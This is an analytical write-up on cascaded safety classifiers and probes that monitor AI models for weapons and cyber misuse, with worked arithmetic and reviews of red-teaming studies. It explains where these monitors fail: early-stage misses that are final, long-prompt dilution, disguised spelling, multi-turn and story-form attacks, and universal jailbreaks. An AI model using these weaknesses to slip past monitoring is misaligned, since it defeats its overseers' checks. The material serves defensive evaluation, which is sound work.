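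The 50 ms average combines a 10 ms delay for nineteen requests in twenty with an 810 ms delay for the twentieth. The long delays are likely to fall on the same people, because penetration testers and microbiologists send the kind of request that stage 1 escalates. If stage 1 escalated everything one of these users sent, that user's mean delay would be 810 ms.

The developer now adds stage 3 to reduce the number of false flags.

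| | Harmful exchanges caught | Legitimate exchanges flagged | Cost per exchange | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 98 | 500,000 | 0.01 | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 93 | 5,000 | 0.06 | 50 ms | 810 ms |
| Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 88 | 500 | 0.065 | 52 ms | 3.8 s |

Stage 3 takes almost four times as long as stage 2 and costs ten times as much, but adding it raises the mean delay by less than 2 ms and the cost by less than a tenth, because only about 5,100 exchanges a day reach it. Under the strict rule, greater depth reduces coverage and increases the worst-case delay but hardly affects the mean delay. A developer that reports only the mean delay of its safeguards therefore reveals very little about how deep they are or how long the slowest decisions take.

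Whether stage 3 is worth adding depends on the harm at stake. Each day it spares about 4,500 legitimate users from being blocked and lets about five more harmful exchanges through, or roughly 970 users spared per harmful exchange. By the reasoning behind the safety margin, the developer should add it only if letting one harmful exchange through does less than about 970 times the harm of blocking a legitimate one. That could well be true of a request for a minor hacking tool but is much less likely for a request for help with a pathogen, so the same company might reasonably use a deeper cascade for cyber misuse than for biological misuse.

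The developer could instead lower the thresholds of all three stages to recover some of the lost recall, but that would bring back some of the false flags and mean paying to run the expensive stages more often.

### Why a miss at stage 1 is final

Two of the 100 harmful exchanges in the example never reach stage 2, so the cascade could not catch more than 98 even if stages 2 and 3 were perfect. In the formula, R is r₁ multiplied by numbers no greater than 1, so it can't exceed r₁. The same limit applies under the two-threshold rule, because a score below the lower threshold also ends the examination.

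Stage 1 limits the cascade's scope as well as its recall. If a developer trains stage 1 only on cyber and biological misuse, but trains stage 2 on chemical misuse as well, stage 1 is unlikely to escalate a purely chemical request. The cascade then misses most chemical misuse, even though stage 2 could detect it.

The formula treats misses as random, but an attacker who finds a wording that stage 1 clears can use it again. New kinds of attack can also get past an early stage in large numbers. Majhi and colleagues trained their classifiers on four collections of attacks and harmful prompts and tested them on five others. The middle stage labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless, confidently enough that the cascade never escalated them. It relied on the vocabulary of its training examples and classified text without that vocabulary as safe. The neural network in the last stage caught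 97.5% of the same attacks when it ran on all of them.

An escalation rule works well when a classifier is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. This was not true of the unfamiliar attacks. A developer can't detect the problem by looking at the exchanges that reach stage 2, because the missed attacks are not among them.

Checking a random sample of cleared exchanges is a weak way to find missed attacks when harm is rare. In the invented example, stage 1 clears about 9.5 million exchanges a day, two of which are harmful. Running stage 2 on a random 1% of them would add 95,000 runs a day, raise the total cost by about 16% and find a missed attack roughly once every 50 days. A developer learns more from attacks by its own testers and from searching stored traffic for patterns across many requests.

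If an early stage's verdict is final, later stages also cannot correct any kind of error it makes. Majhi and colleagues put a filter that matches fixed text patterns in front of the middle stage. It settled about 18% of the familiar test prompts in under a millisecond each, and the mean delay fell from 49 to 32 ms. But F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.968 to 0.909. Adding the neural network at the end raised F1 only to 0.911, because 98% of the prompts never reached it.

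### How rare harm affects the share of flags that are right

With two stages, the cascade in the example flags about 5,093 exchanges a day, of which only 93, or less than 2%, are harmful. With three stages, the harmful share rises to 15%. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 93 harmful exchanges, the system could wrongly flag only 93 of about 10 million legitimate ones, or roughly one in 107,000. Viola and Jones had the same difficulty detecting faces. A single large classifier that found 95% of the faces made one false detection in about 14,000 image windows, and they judged that practical use required closer to one in a million.

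A stage's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false positive rate, measures how much the stage contributes. A flag from the stage multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by this ratio. Before any stage runs, the odds in the example are 100 harmful exchanges to about 10 million legitimate ones, or 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6 for stage 1 and 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 for stage 2. Multiplying the odds by both gives about 1 to 54, which matches the 93 correct flags among 5,093.

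In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to automated tests of AI models, in which a program decides whether an attack has worked. They found that most of the successes their tool reported were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Using assumed rather than measured error rates, they calculate how much a second check would help. If 5% of attempts succeed, and a scorer based on text patterns flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, only about one in seven of the attempts it flags is a real success. Adding a judge that accepts 85% of the flagged successes and 10% of the flagged failures raises that share to 57%, but the judge also discards about 7 of the 45 real successes that the scorer finds in every 1,000 attempts.

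A low share of correct flags matters less when a flag leads only to a weaker model than when it leads to a suspended account. If about 2% of flags were correct, a developer that suspended everyone its cascade flagged would suspend more than 50 innocent users for each guilty one. Human reviewers would need to read about 55 flagged conversations to find one harmful exchange.

### When stages make the same mistakes

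Likelihood ratios multiply in this way only if the stages make their mistakes independently. The product formulas for R and F don't need that assumption, because they use each stage's error rates on the exchanges that reach it. A developer might mistakenly measure stage 2's error rates on ordinary traffic and use those in the formulas. Legitimate exchanges reach stage 2 only if they already looked suspicious to stage 1, and Viola and Jones warn that later stages receive harder examples than earlier ones and make more false positives at the same recall.

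The problem is worst when the stages are similar. Noumi and colleagues describe this similarity with a parameter, ρ, that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes instead of classifying inputs independently. As ρ rises, the second stage's likelihood ratio falls, reaching 1 at ρ = 1, where a flag from the second stage adds no information.

As a simple version of this model, suppose that stage 2 in the invented example repeats stage 1's verdict on a share ρ of the exchanges that reach it and classifies the rest independently. Its false positive rate is then ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.01, and its recall is ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.95.

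| ρ | Likelihood ratio of stage 2 | Harmful exchanges caught | Legitimate exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 93 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 94 | 54,500 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 96 | 252,500 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 500,000 |

If stage 2 repeats stage 1's decision in even one case out of ten, the number of legitimate users the system flags rises elevenfold. At ρ = 1, stage 2 always repeats stage 1, so the system flags exactly what stage 1 alone would have flagged, and half a million people wait 800 ms longer.

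Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend a second stage that differs substantially from the first. It could use a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule applied to something the first model can't fake. They argue that two differently worded prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay. The advice is sound, but it is hard to make the two stages' errors truly independent. Majhi and colleagues compared a classifier based on word counts with a neural network and found that only 23% of their errors on familiar attacks were shared, which they take as evidence that the two fail on different inputs. But each was wrong on about 4% of the prompts, so if their errors had been independent, only about 2% would have been shared. The overlap was probably higher because some prompts are hard for any classifier.

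Under the strict rule, a cascade catches more harmful exchanges when its stages miss the same ones. Suppose stage 1 would miss two of 100 harmful exchanges and stage 2 would miss five if it saw all 100. The cascade catches 95 if the two are among the five, and 93 if the misses don't overlap. Making the stages more different therefore reduces false flags but can slightly reduce recall, because an attacker needs to get past only one stage and has more kinds of weakness to choose from.

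### What the two-threshold rule gains and costs

The upper threshold addresses this weakness. The system immediately flags any exchange that stage 1 scores extremely high, so a mistake by stage 2 can no longer let it through.

Suppose the developer adds an upper threshold to stage 1 in the two-stage example, and 60 of the 98 escalated harmful exchanges reach it, along with 1,000 legitimate ones. The system flags these immediately and escalates the rest. Stage 2 then receives 38 harmful exchanges and catches about 36 of them, assuming its recall is still 95%, which raises the total caught from 93 to 96. The number of legitimate users flagged rises from 5,000 to about 5,990, because stage 2 would have cleared nearly all of the 1,000. Each additional catch comes with about 330 false flags, compared with an average of 54 for the catches the strict cascade already made. About 1,060 exchanges also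 get their final decision after 10 ms instead of 810 ms.

The upper threshold helps only with harmful exchanges that score very high at stage 1 but that stage 2 would have wrongly cleared. If stage 2 makes mistakes only on exchanges that also get uncertain scores at stage 1, the threshold catches nothing extra and only adds false flags. It is most useful when the stages have different strengths, for example when stage 1 detects a familiar attack that a more general model at stage 2 would wrongly clear.

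Changing the upper threshold doesn't recover harmful exchanges that stage 1 clears. To catch those, the developer has to lower the lower threshold so that stage 1 escalates more exchanges. Suppose it then escalates 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 98, and 10% of the legitimate ones instead of 5%. Stage 2 runs 500,000 more times a day to catch about one more harmful exchange. The cost per exchange nearly doubles, to 0.11, and the mean delay rises from 50 to 90 ms.

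Widening the band between the thresholds helps more against unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones. Majhi and colleagues compared escalating prompts that scored within 0.05 of 0.5 with escalating those within 0.15. On familiar attacks and disguised versions of them, the wider band changed F1 by at most 0.002 and added 1 to 2 ms of delay. On unfamiliar attacks, it raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 and added about 3.5 ms. A developer that tunes the band on known attacks will therefore see little reason to widen it, even though doing so would improve detection of new ones. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) also reports a steady gain from escalation on a multilingual test, where sending 62% of prompts to the larger model instead of 43% raised F1 from 77.4 to 81.1 out of 100.

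Escalating more cases doesn't always reduce errors, even ignoring the extra compute. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by sending about 8% of cases to the language model, and the error rose when they sent more. If the probe is right about a clear case, a second classifier can only introduce a mistake.

### A measured example from security logs

Companies have used staged detection on their computer logs for much longer than on chatbot conversations. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured such a cascade in November 2026 on simulated logs from a 200-person company. Simple detectors read every event and produce signals. A second stage combines signals about the same person or device into alerts, and a language model then selects which alerts a human analyst should see.

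| Stage | Volume per day | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 422,509 events | about 1 microsecond per event for the simplest |
| Combining signals | 4,732 signals | 4 to 5 microseconds per event |
| Language model | 85 alerts | 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert |

The volume falls by a factor of about 5,000 from the first stage to the last, while the processing time rises by a factor of at least 180,000 between the second stage and the third. Averaged over all events, even the slower of the two language models adds only about 1.2 ms per event. Part of the drop in volume comes from grouping related signals into one alert, so the figures aren't pure escalation rates. The delay is also easier to tolerate than in a chatbot because nobody is waiting for a reply while the model examines alerts.

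The last stage removed about 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. That loss of 31% to 44% is far worse than the 5% assumed for stage 3 in the invented example, and it cut overall recall from 53% to between 30% and 37%. The strict rule can therefore miss many attacks when the last stage too readily dismisses alerts as innocent activity.

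Canale then tested a complete system with better early stages and something close to an upper threshold. Alerts with a high enough risk score went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals, and the model could dismiss the remaining alerts only if it was very confident. Of the 127 attacks that the early stages detected, 102 went straight to analysts. The model dismissed none of the other 25, while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In a repeat on three new simulated periods, it dismissed four attacks. Most of the improvement came from the better early stages. The limits on what the model could dismiss added only about two percentage points of recall, along with 2.5 more false alarms a day.

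The early stages also caused most of the complete system's misses. In the first three simulated periods, 82 of the 209 attacks never produced an alert for the model to process. On types of attack that Canale had kept out of the tuning, the system detected 14 of 81.

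## What the stages are made of, and how they performed in experiments

The stages of a cascade differ in what they read and how much computation they need. Developers choose mainly among four kinds.

| Kind of stage | What it reads | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The main model's activations | Almost nothing |
| Small text classifier | Counts of words and short strings of characters | A few milliseconds to about 50 ms on an ordinary processor |
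| Fine-tuned exchange classifier | The request and the reply so far | One pass of a smaller language model over all the text |
| Prompted language model | The text, plus written instructions for judging it | A run of a general-purpose model, plus any reasoning it writes before its verdict |

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's openly available Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much computation a probe needs. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. This makes it practical for a developer to run a probe on every token of every exchange. But a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe.

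A small text classifier scores prompts without using a language model. Majhi and colleagues built several that convert a prompt into as many as 20,000 numbers, which record how often particular words, word pairs and strings of three to five characters occur. Those that are common across all prompts count for less. A simple statistical method then turns the numbers into a score. The fastest version took 3.4 ms per prompt, at an estimated cost of $0.17 per million prompts, compared with $13.54 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers combined timings from their own machines with Amazon's list prices, so the ratio of the two costs is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

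A developer makes a fine-tuned exchange classifier by training a small language model further on labelled exchanges to score their harmfulness. Unlike word counts, the classifier can take word order and context into account.

A prompted language model needs no special training. The developer gives it instructions and the text to check, and can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the model answered yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. They tried nine sets of instructions, and none of the alternatives beat the original on both missed attacks and false alarms. They warn that monitoring all traffic with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost of the service. A reasoning model costs even more because it writes out intermediate steps before it decides, which is a good reason to put it late in a cascade, as OpenAI does.

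### How a probe scores a reply while the model writes it

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues designed goes through four steps at each token:

1. The main model computes a list of activations at each of its layers. The probe joins these lists into one long list, ψ.
2. The probe computes its weighted sum, z = w·ψ + b, which is called a logit. A positive logit points towards harm, and a negative one points away from it.
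3. The probe averages the logit with those of the tokens just before it.
4. It converts this average, z̄, into a score between 0 and 1, using p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z̄)).

The averaging matters because a single flag stops the whole reply. Suppose that 15 of the last 16 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6, perhaps because a harmless reply mentions a toxin by name. That one token would score 0.998 by itself, but the average over the 16 tokens is about −3.4, which gives a score of 0.03. If twelve of the tokens had a logit of 6, the average would be 3.5 and the score 0.97. (These logits are invented.)

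The team used a plain average over 16 tokens in training. For deployment they switched to an exponential moving average, which adds a fixed share of the new logit to the remaining share of the old average. If the share is one eighth, a single logit of 6 raises the average from −4 to −2.75. The system only has to store one number per reply instead of the last 16 logits. Smoothing also delays detection a little. With these numbers, the score would pass 0.9 only after eight harmful tokens in a row.

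Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies might begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one reply and harmless in the other, pushing the probe towards a score of 0.5 on it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to e^(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the token's average logit and τ controls how strongly the weights favour suspicious tokens. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token with an average logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one at −4. The harmless paragraph then has almost no influence, while training heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

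They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. None of them had contributed to the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. More attacks succeeded when the probe used fewer layers, or when it lacked the averaging or the weighting. The probe did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and almost as well as a classifier tuned from Haiku 4.5.

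The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared, so attacks may succeed more often than the test reported. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers. That would matter to the scientist at the vaccine laboratory, because a system that refuses 0.1% of requests in general conversation could refuse a much higher share of requests from biologists.

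### Testing exchange classifiers against separate ones

The attacks that got past Anthropic's separate request and reply classifiers often make the main model's answers worse, because it has to decode and encode text while it solves the problem. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

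They then had red-teamers attack the designs to compare them. Each red-teamer tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against a rubric listing the points a full answer should contain, which the team derived from the replies of a model without safeguards. Under the grading instructions that Sharma and colleagues published for the 2025 system, for example, the grader checks how many of the listed topics the answer covers, whether it uses the key terms in the right context and whether it gives concrete steps.

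Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. An attack that extracted complete answers to exactly five questions would not count. The measure is therefore more informative about methods that work broadly than about an attacker who needs only one answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by red-teamers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
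|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rate at which red-teamers found attacks. Against the separate classifiers, they found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions, after what they reported as an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The new design used 50% more compute because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now read both the request and the reply, which a smaller model had previously checked.

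The two systems protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The team argues that this difference hardly matters, because earlier work found that how robust the whole system is depends mostly on the strength of its classifiers.

### Making the exchange classifier cheaper

Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one to reduce compute. They tuned the larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller one from an internal model about a third the size of Haiku. They set the first stage's threshold to escalate the vast majority of known attacks, and the second stage's to flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone.

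This cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and had nearly the same rate of discovery. The newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient way of running it cut compute by a factor of three, and adding a first stage cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

No participant in the bounty programme found a single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that a well-resourced attacker would fail.

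### The version built for production

In the last system, a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier and monitors every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier tuned from Haiku 4.5. The second stage's verdict does not replace the first's. Instead, the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

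Suppose the system flags an exchange when the final logit is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the exchange goes through. If the probe gives 5 and the classifier still gives −3, the result is 1.4, and the system flags the exchange. The second stage can thus overrule a mild suspicion but not a strong one. This has much the same effect as an upper threshold, except that the larger classifier still runs. (The logits and the threshold are invented, but the weights are from the paper.)

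Combining the scores works because the two stages tend to make different mistakes. On the red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two text-reading classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together stopped more attacks than any other pair, even though the team had trained them on the same kind of data. The team chose the weights for this comparison using the test set, which inflates every pair's results, but equal weights did almost as well.

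From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score exchanges but don't block them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The team reports that the system used roughly 40 times less compute than their single exchange classifier, which used the most of the four designs. It used about 29 times less than the separate request and reply classifiers. If those classifiers added about 23% to compute, as the 2025 system did, the new system would add less than 1%.

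The improvement in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, roughly a sevenfold improvement on the 2025 system's 0.38%. But their own version of separate classifiers refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced compute but slightly increased refusals. The measurements also come from different periods and models, so differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point may mean little.

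Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not produce answers to all eight questions in the required detail. This is a good result for a system that uses so little compute, but one discovery is too few to rank the system against the others. A gap at least as large as the one in the table would occur about 15% of the time if the production system were no stronger than the separate classifiers and every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

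The discovery times are also inconclusive. Finding a high-risk vulnerability took 33 hours on average for the two-classifier cascade and longer for the single exchange classifier. The production system had only one such discovery, which took 30 hours. The team points out that this is the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. That measure favours a system with only one discovery, because the quickest of several discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one.

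In the campaigns against the two later systems, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old ones with their rubrics, and changed the rewards. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the later systems may be stronger than the table suggests.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own classifiers and models, with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers were people who could adapt to each refusal, which makes the evidence much stronger than results from a fixed list of prompts. The tests do not show that the same design would work for cyber misuse, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart. Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, which a test of the classifier alone would not reveal.

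### Probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. They applied the probes only to the user's prompts, including earlier turns of a conversation, and not to the model's replies. They deliberately tested the probes on material that differed from the training data. The harmless test prompts were ordinary coding requests, legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, and whole code collections that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attacks included short requests, requests buried in long code, conversations that gradually became malicious, and requests disguised with published jailbreaks.

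Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe averages its logits over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the average. For example, 100 tokens with a logit of 6 among 900,000 with a logit of −4 raise the average by only about 0.001. In the tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

Taking the highest logit instead of the average solves that problem but raises the risk of false alarms, because a prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to trigger one. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The team selected a design between the two. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with more weight on the tokens that matter most for the decision, and then takes the highest of these averages.

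| Type of error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
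| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The team also trained a probe directly on long prompts. This lowered the weighted error slightly, to 2.4%, but training cost 22 times as much. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found one that reached an error of 2.5% after training only on short prompts.

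The weighted error in the last row of the table counts the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as the rate on security questions. That suits a company whose users mostly write ordinary code, but a penetration tester would care most about the security questions, which hardly affect the total. A system can have a low weighted error and still miss a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns.

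In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had slightly lower weighted errors than any probe, so the results don't support their claim that their best probe outperforms all the language models. The uncertainty is large enough that another test could easily produce a different order. The results better support the finding that a probe can come close to a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

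### A probe and a language model together

The language model does better on attacks that develop over several turns or take the form of a story, while the probe does better on published jailbreaks and wrongly flags fewer security questions. These differences suggest why combining them worked better than using either one alone. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

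The paper's main text puts the share of prompts sent to the language model at 8%, but an appendix puts it at about 3% for the same setting. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts were unusually short. The team plotted the results by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make a cascade look a little better than it would on new data.

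Flash worked better as the second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. On the test sets, Pro wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed more attacks of every kind.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the stories by rewriting each harmful request as part of a narrative. A rewrite counted as a successful attack only if it got past the monitor and the main model's reply was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The second condition excludes rewrites that had become harmless. The team calls the method adaptive red-teaming, but the final version made only one attempt per request. In earlier trials, an attacking model that learned from its failures over several rounds did no better than one that repeated its first attempt. Jailbreak specialists might well learn more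 from a refusal than that model did.

The team concludes that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has still used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study supports using probes to make monitoring affordable, but gives little reason to rely on them against a persistent attacker.

### Classifiers that run on ordinary processors

Majhi and colleagues, from the Indian university BITS Pilani and the company Trustwise, asked whether a safety classifier needs a graphics processor. They collected about 43,500 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them attacks or harmful requests. They tested classifiers on familiar attacks, on sources kept out of training, and on familiar attacks with altered spelling and invisible characters. The table gives F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

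| Classifier | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a linear classifier | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| Word and character counts with decision trees | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Small neural network (Mamba, 130 million parameters) | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |

The results on familiar attacks show convincingly that counting words works almost as well as running a language model when prompts resemble the training data. The other two columns are harder to interpret. In the unfamiliar set, 97% of the prompts are malicious, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985. The existing product PromptGuard scored 0.984 and wrongly flagged all 100 harmless prompts.

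Differences in training may also explain much of the gap between the classifiers. When the researchers trained Gemma on a mixture of all nine sources, its score on the "unfamiliar" set rose from 0.795 to 0.997. It is unclear whether they also trained the Mamba network on that mixture. If they did, its high score doesn't show that it can recognise new kinds of attack, and it would be a less dependable last stage than the results suggest.

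The effect of the escalation margin, the distance from 0.5 within which a score counts as unsure, is uncertain for a similar reason. In the main results, widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 helped only with unfamiliar attacks. An appendix repeats the test on disguised spelling and gets very different figures:

| Margin | F1, decision trees first | Escalated | F1, linear classifier first | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
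| 0.05 | 0.346 | 3.6% | 0.492 | 6.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.429 | 11.3% | 0.590 | 19.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.514 | 20.0% | 0.717 | 35.9% |
| 0.35 | 0.645 | 34.4% | 0.825 | 54.6% |

In the main results, the cascade that started with decision trees scored about 0.94 on disguised spelling at both margins tested. The most likely explanation is that its first stage had trained on disguised examples, while the one in the appendix had trained only on clean text. If so, the apparent strength of word counts against disguises depends on training on those same disguises, and the appendix results are a better guide to performance on new ones. Widening the margin recovers much of the lost accuracy, but only by sending a third to a half of all prompts to the stage that needs more compute, which removes much of the reason for having a lighter first stage.

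The researchers also trained a separate classifier to decide which prompts to escalate. It did slightly better than a fixed margin of 0.10 on familiar attacks, escalating only 1.1% of prompts, but worse on disguised ones, with an F1 of 0.314 against the margin's 0.387. It had learned from familiar attacks when to accept the first stage's result, and it accepted wrong results once the spelling changed.

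The classifiers that need little compute read one prompt at a time, so the researchers tested them on 500 made-up conversations in which a request becomes harmful over five turns. The linear classifier flagged 96% of the conversations, but in 71% of the 500 it reacted only at the last turn, where the harmful request appears in full. The decision trees flagged every conversation, usually by the second turn. The researchers point out that they wrote the conversations from fixed templates, so the trees may have detected the templates' wording instead of the growing danger.

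None of the attackers in this study adapted to the classifiers. The prompts came from public collections and fixed transformations and covered harmful requests in general, without separating out cyber, biological or chemical misuse.

### Why toxicity and personal data are poor substitutes for weapons misuse

Majhi and colleagues also tested their classifiers on abusive language and on personal data such as names and addresses. Scores on these tasks are not evidence about safety classifiers in general. To measure each task's difficulty, the researchers gave a very simple classifier a growing number of words and word pairs.

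For personal data, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.988 using 100 words, and using 20,000 added almost nothing. Nearly any classifier would do well on this task, since 88% of the examples contained personal data and flagging every text would have scored 0.938. For toxicity, the score levelled off at about 0.51 however many words the classifier could use. The researchers attribute this to unreliable labels, the small share of toxic examples and disagreement about what counts as toxic.

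A request for help with a weapon has neither property. No short list of words separates a vaccine scientist's question about growing a pathogen from an attacker's. Disagreement over labels is a smaller problem, because a written policy can specify that growing a pathogen is restricted. The classifier has to judge the technical content of the exchange and how much practical help it gives, and counting words in a prompt measures neither.

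In the margin test, the effect of a wider margin depended on the task, so results for personal data or toxicity could mislead a developer choosing a margin for weapons misuse. On personal data, tripling the margin left F1 at 0.990 and added less than 0.1 ms. On toxicity, it raised F1 from 0.773 to 0.797 and added 16 ms. That delay came from mismatched settings. The best threshold for toxicity was 0.15, far from 0.5, so the wider margin sent 99.5% of the texts to the neural network.

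Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise 14 categories of harmful content, scored an F1 of exactly 0 on all three sets of jailbreaks. Most of those prompts try to manipulate a model without mentioning anything harmful, and Meta did not design Llama Guard's categories to cover such attempts.

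## Running cyber, biological and chemical classifiers on the same traffic

Most of the experiments described so far tested one system against one kind of misuse. A deployed model receives cyber, biological and chemical requests mixed in with everything else, so its developer also has to decide which classifiers read which exchanges. There are three basic arrangements:

- In a parallel arrangement, each hazard domain has its own classifier, and every classifier reads every exchange.
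- In a routed arrangement, a fast topic filter reads every exchange and sends it to the specialist classifier for its topic. Exchanges on other topics go no further.
- In a merged arrangement, one classifier reads every exchange and produces a separate score for each domain.

### Delay, cost and retraining

As an invented example, suppose a full-sized classifier takes 800 ms and one unit of compute per exchange, a topic filter takes 10 ms and 0.01 units, and the filter sends one exchange in ten to a specialist.

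| | Parallel | Routed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per exchange | 3 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Mean delay | 800 ms | 90 ms | 800 ms |
| Longest delay | 800 ms | 810 ms | 800 ms |
| Effect of a mistake at the first step | One domain's classifier misses the exchange, but the others still read it | No specialist reads the exchange, or the wrong one does | One confusing input can lower every domain's score |
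| Retraining one domain | Leaves the other classifiers unchanged | Leaves the other specialists unchanged, unless the filter has to change too | Can change the scores for every domain |

If the three classifiers run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest, but the developer pays for all three. A single merged classifier costs a third as much if a model of the same size can learn all three jobs, and saves less if the model has to be larger.

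The routed arrangement uses little compute here only because nine in ten exchanges are not about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A topic filter escalates harmless biology questions as readily as dangerous ones, so the compute needed depends on how often these topics come up. On a coding service where 40% of exchanges touch on security, compute would rise to 0.41 units and the mean delay to 330 ms.

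Developers can also combine the arrangements. Linear probes use so little compute that one for each domain can run in parallel on all traffic, with routing or merging used only for the later stages, which need more compute.

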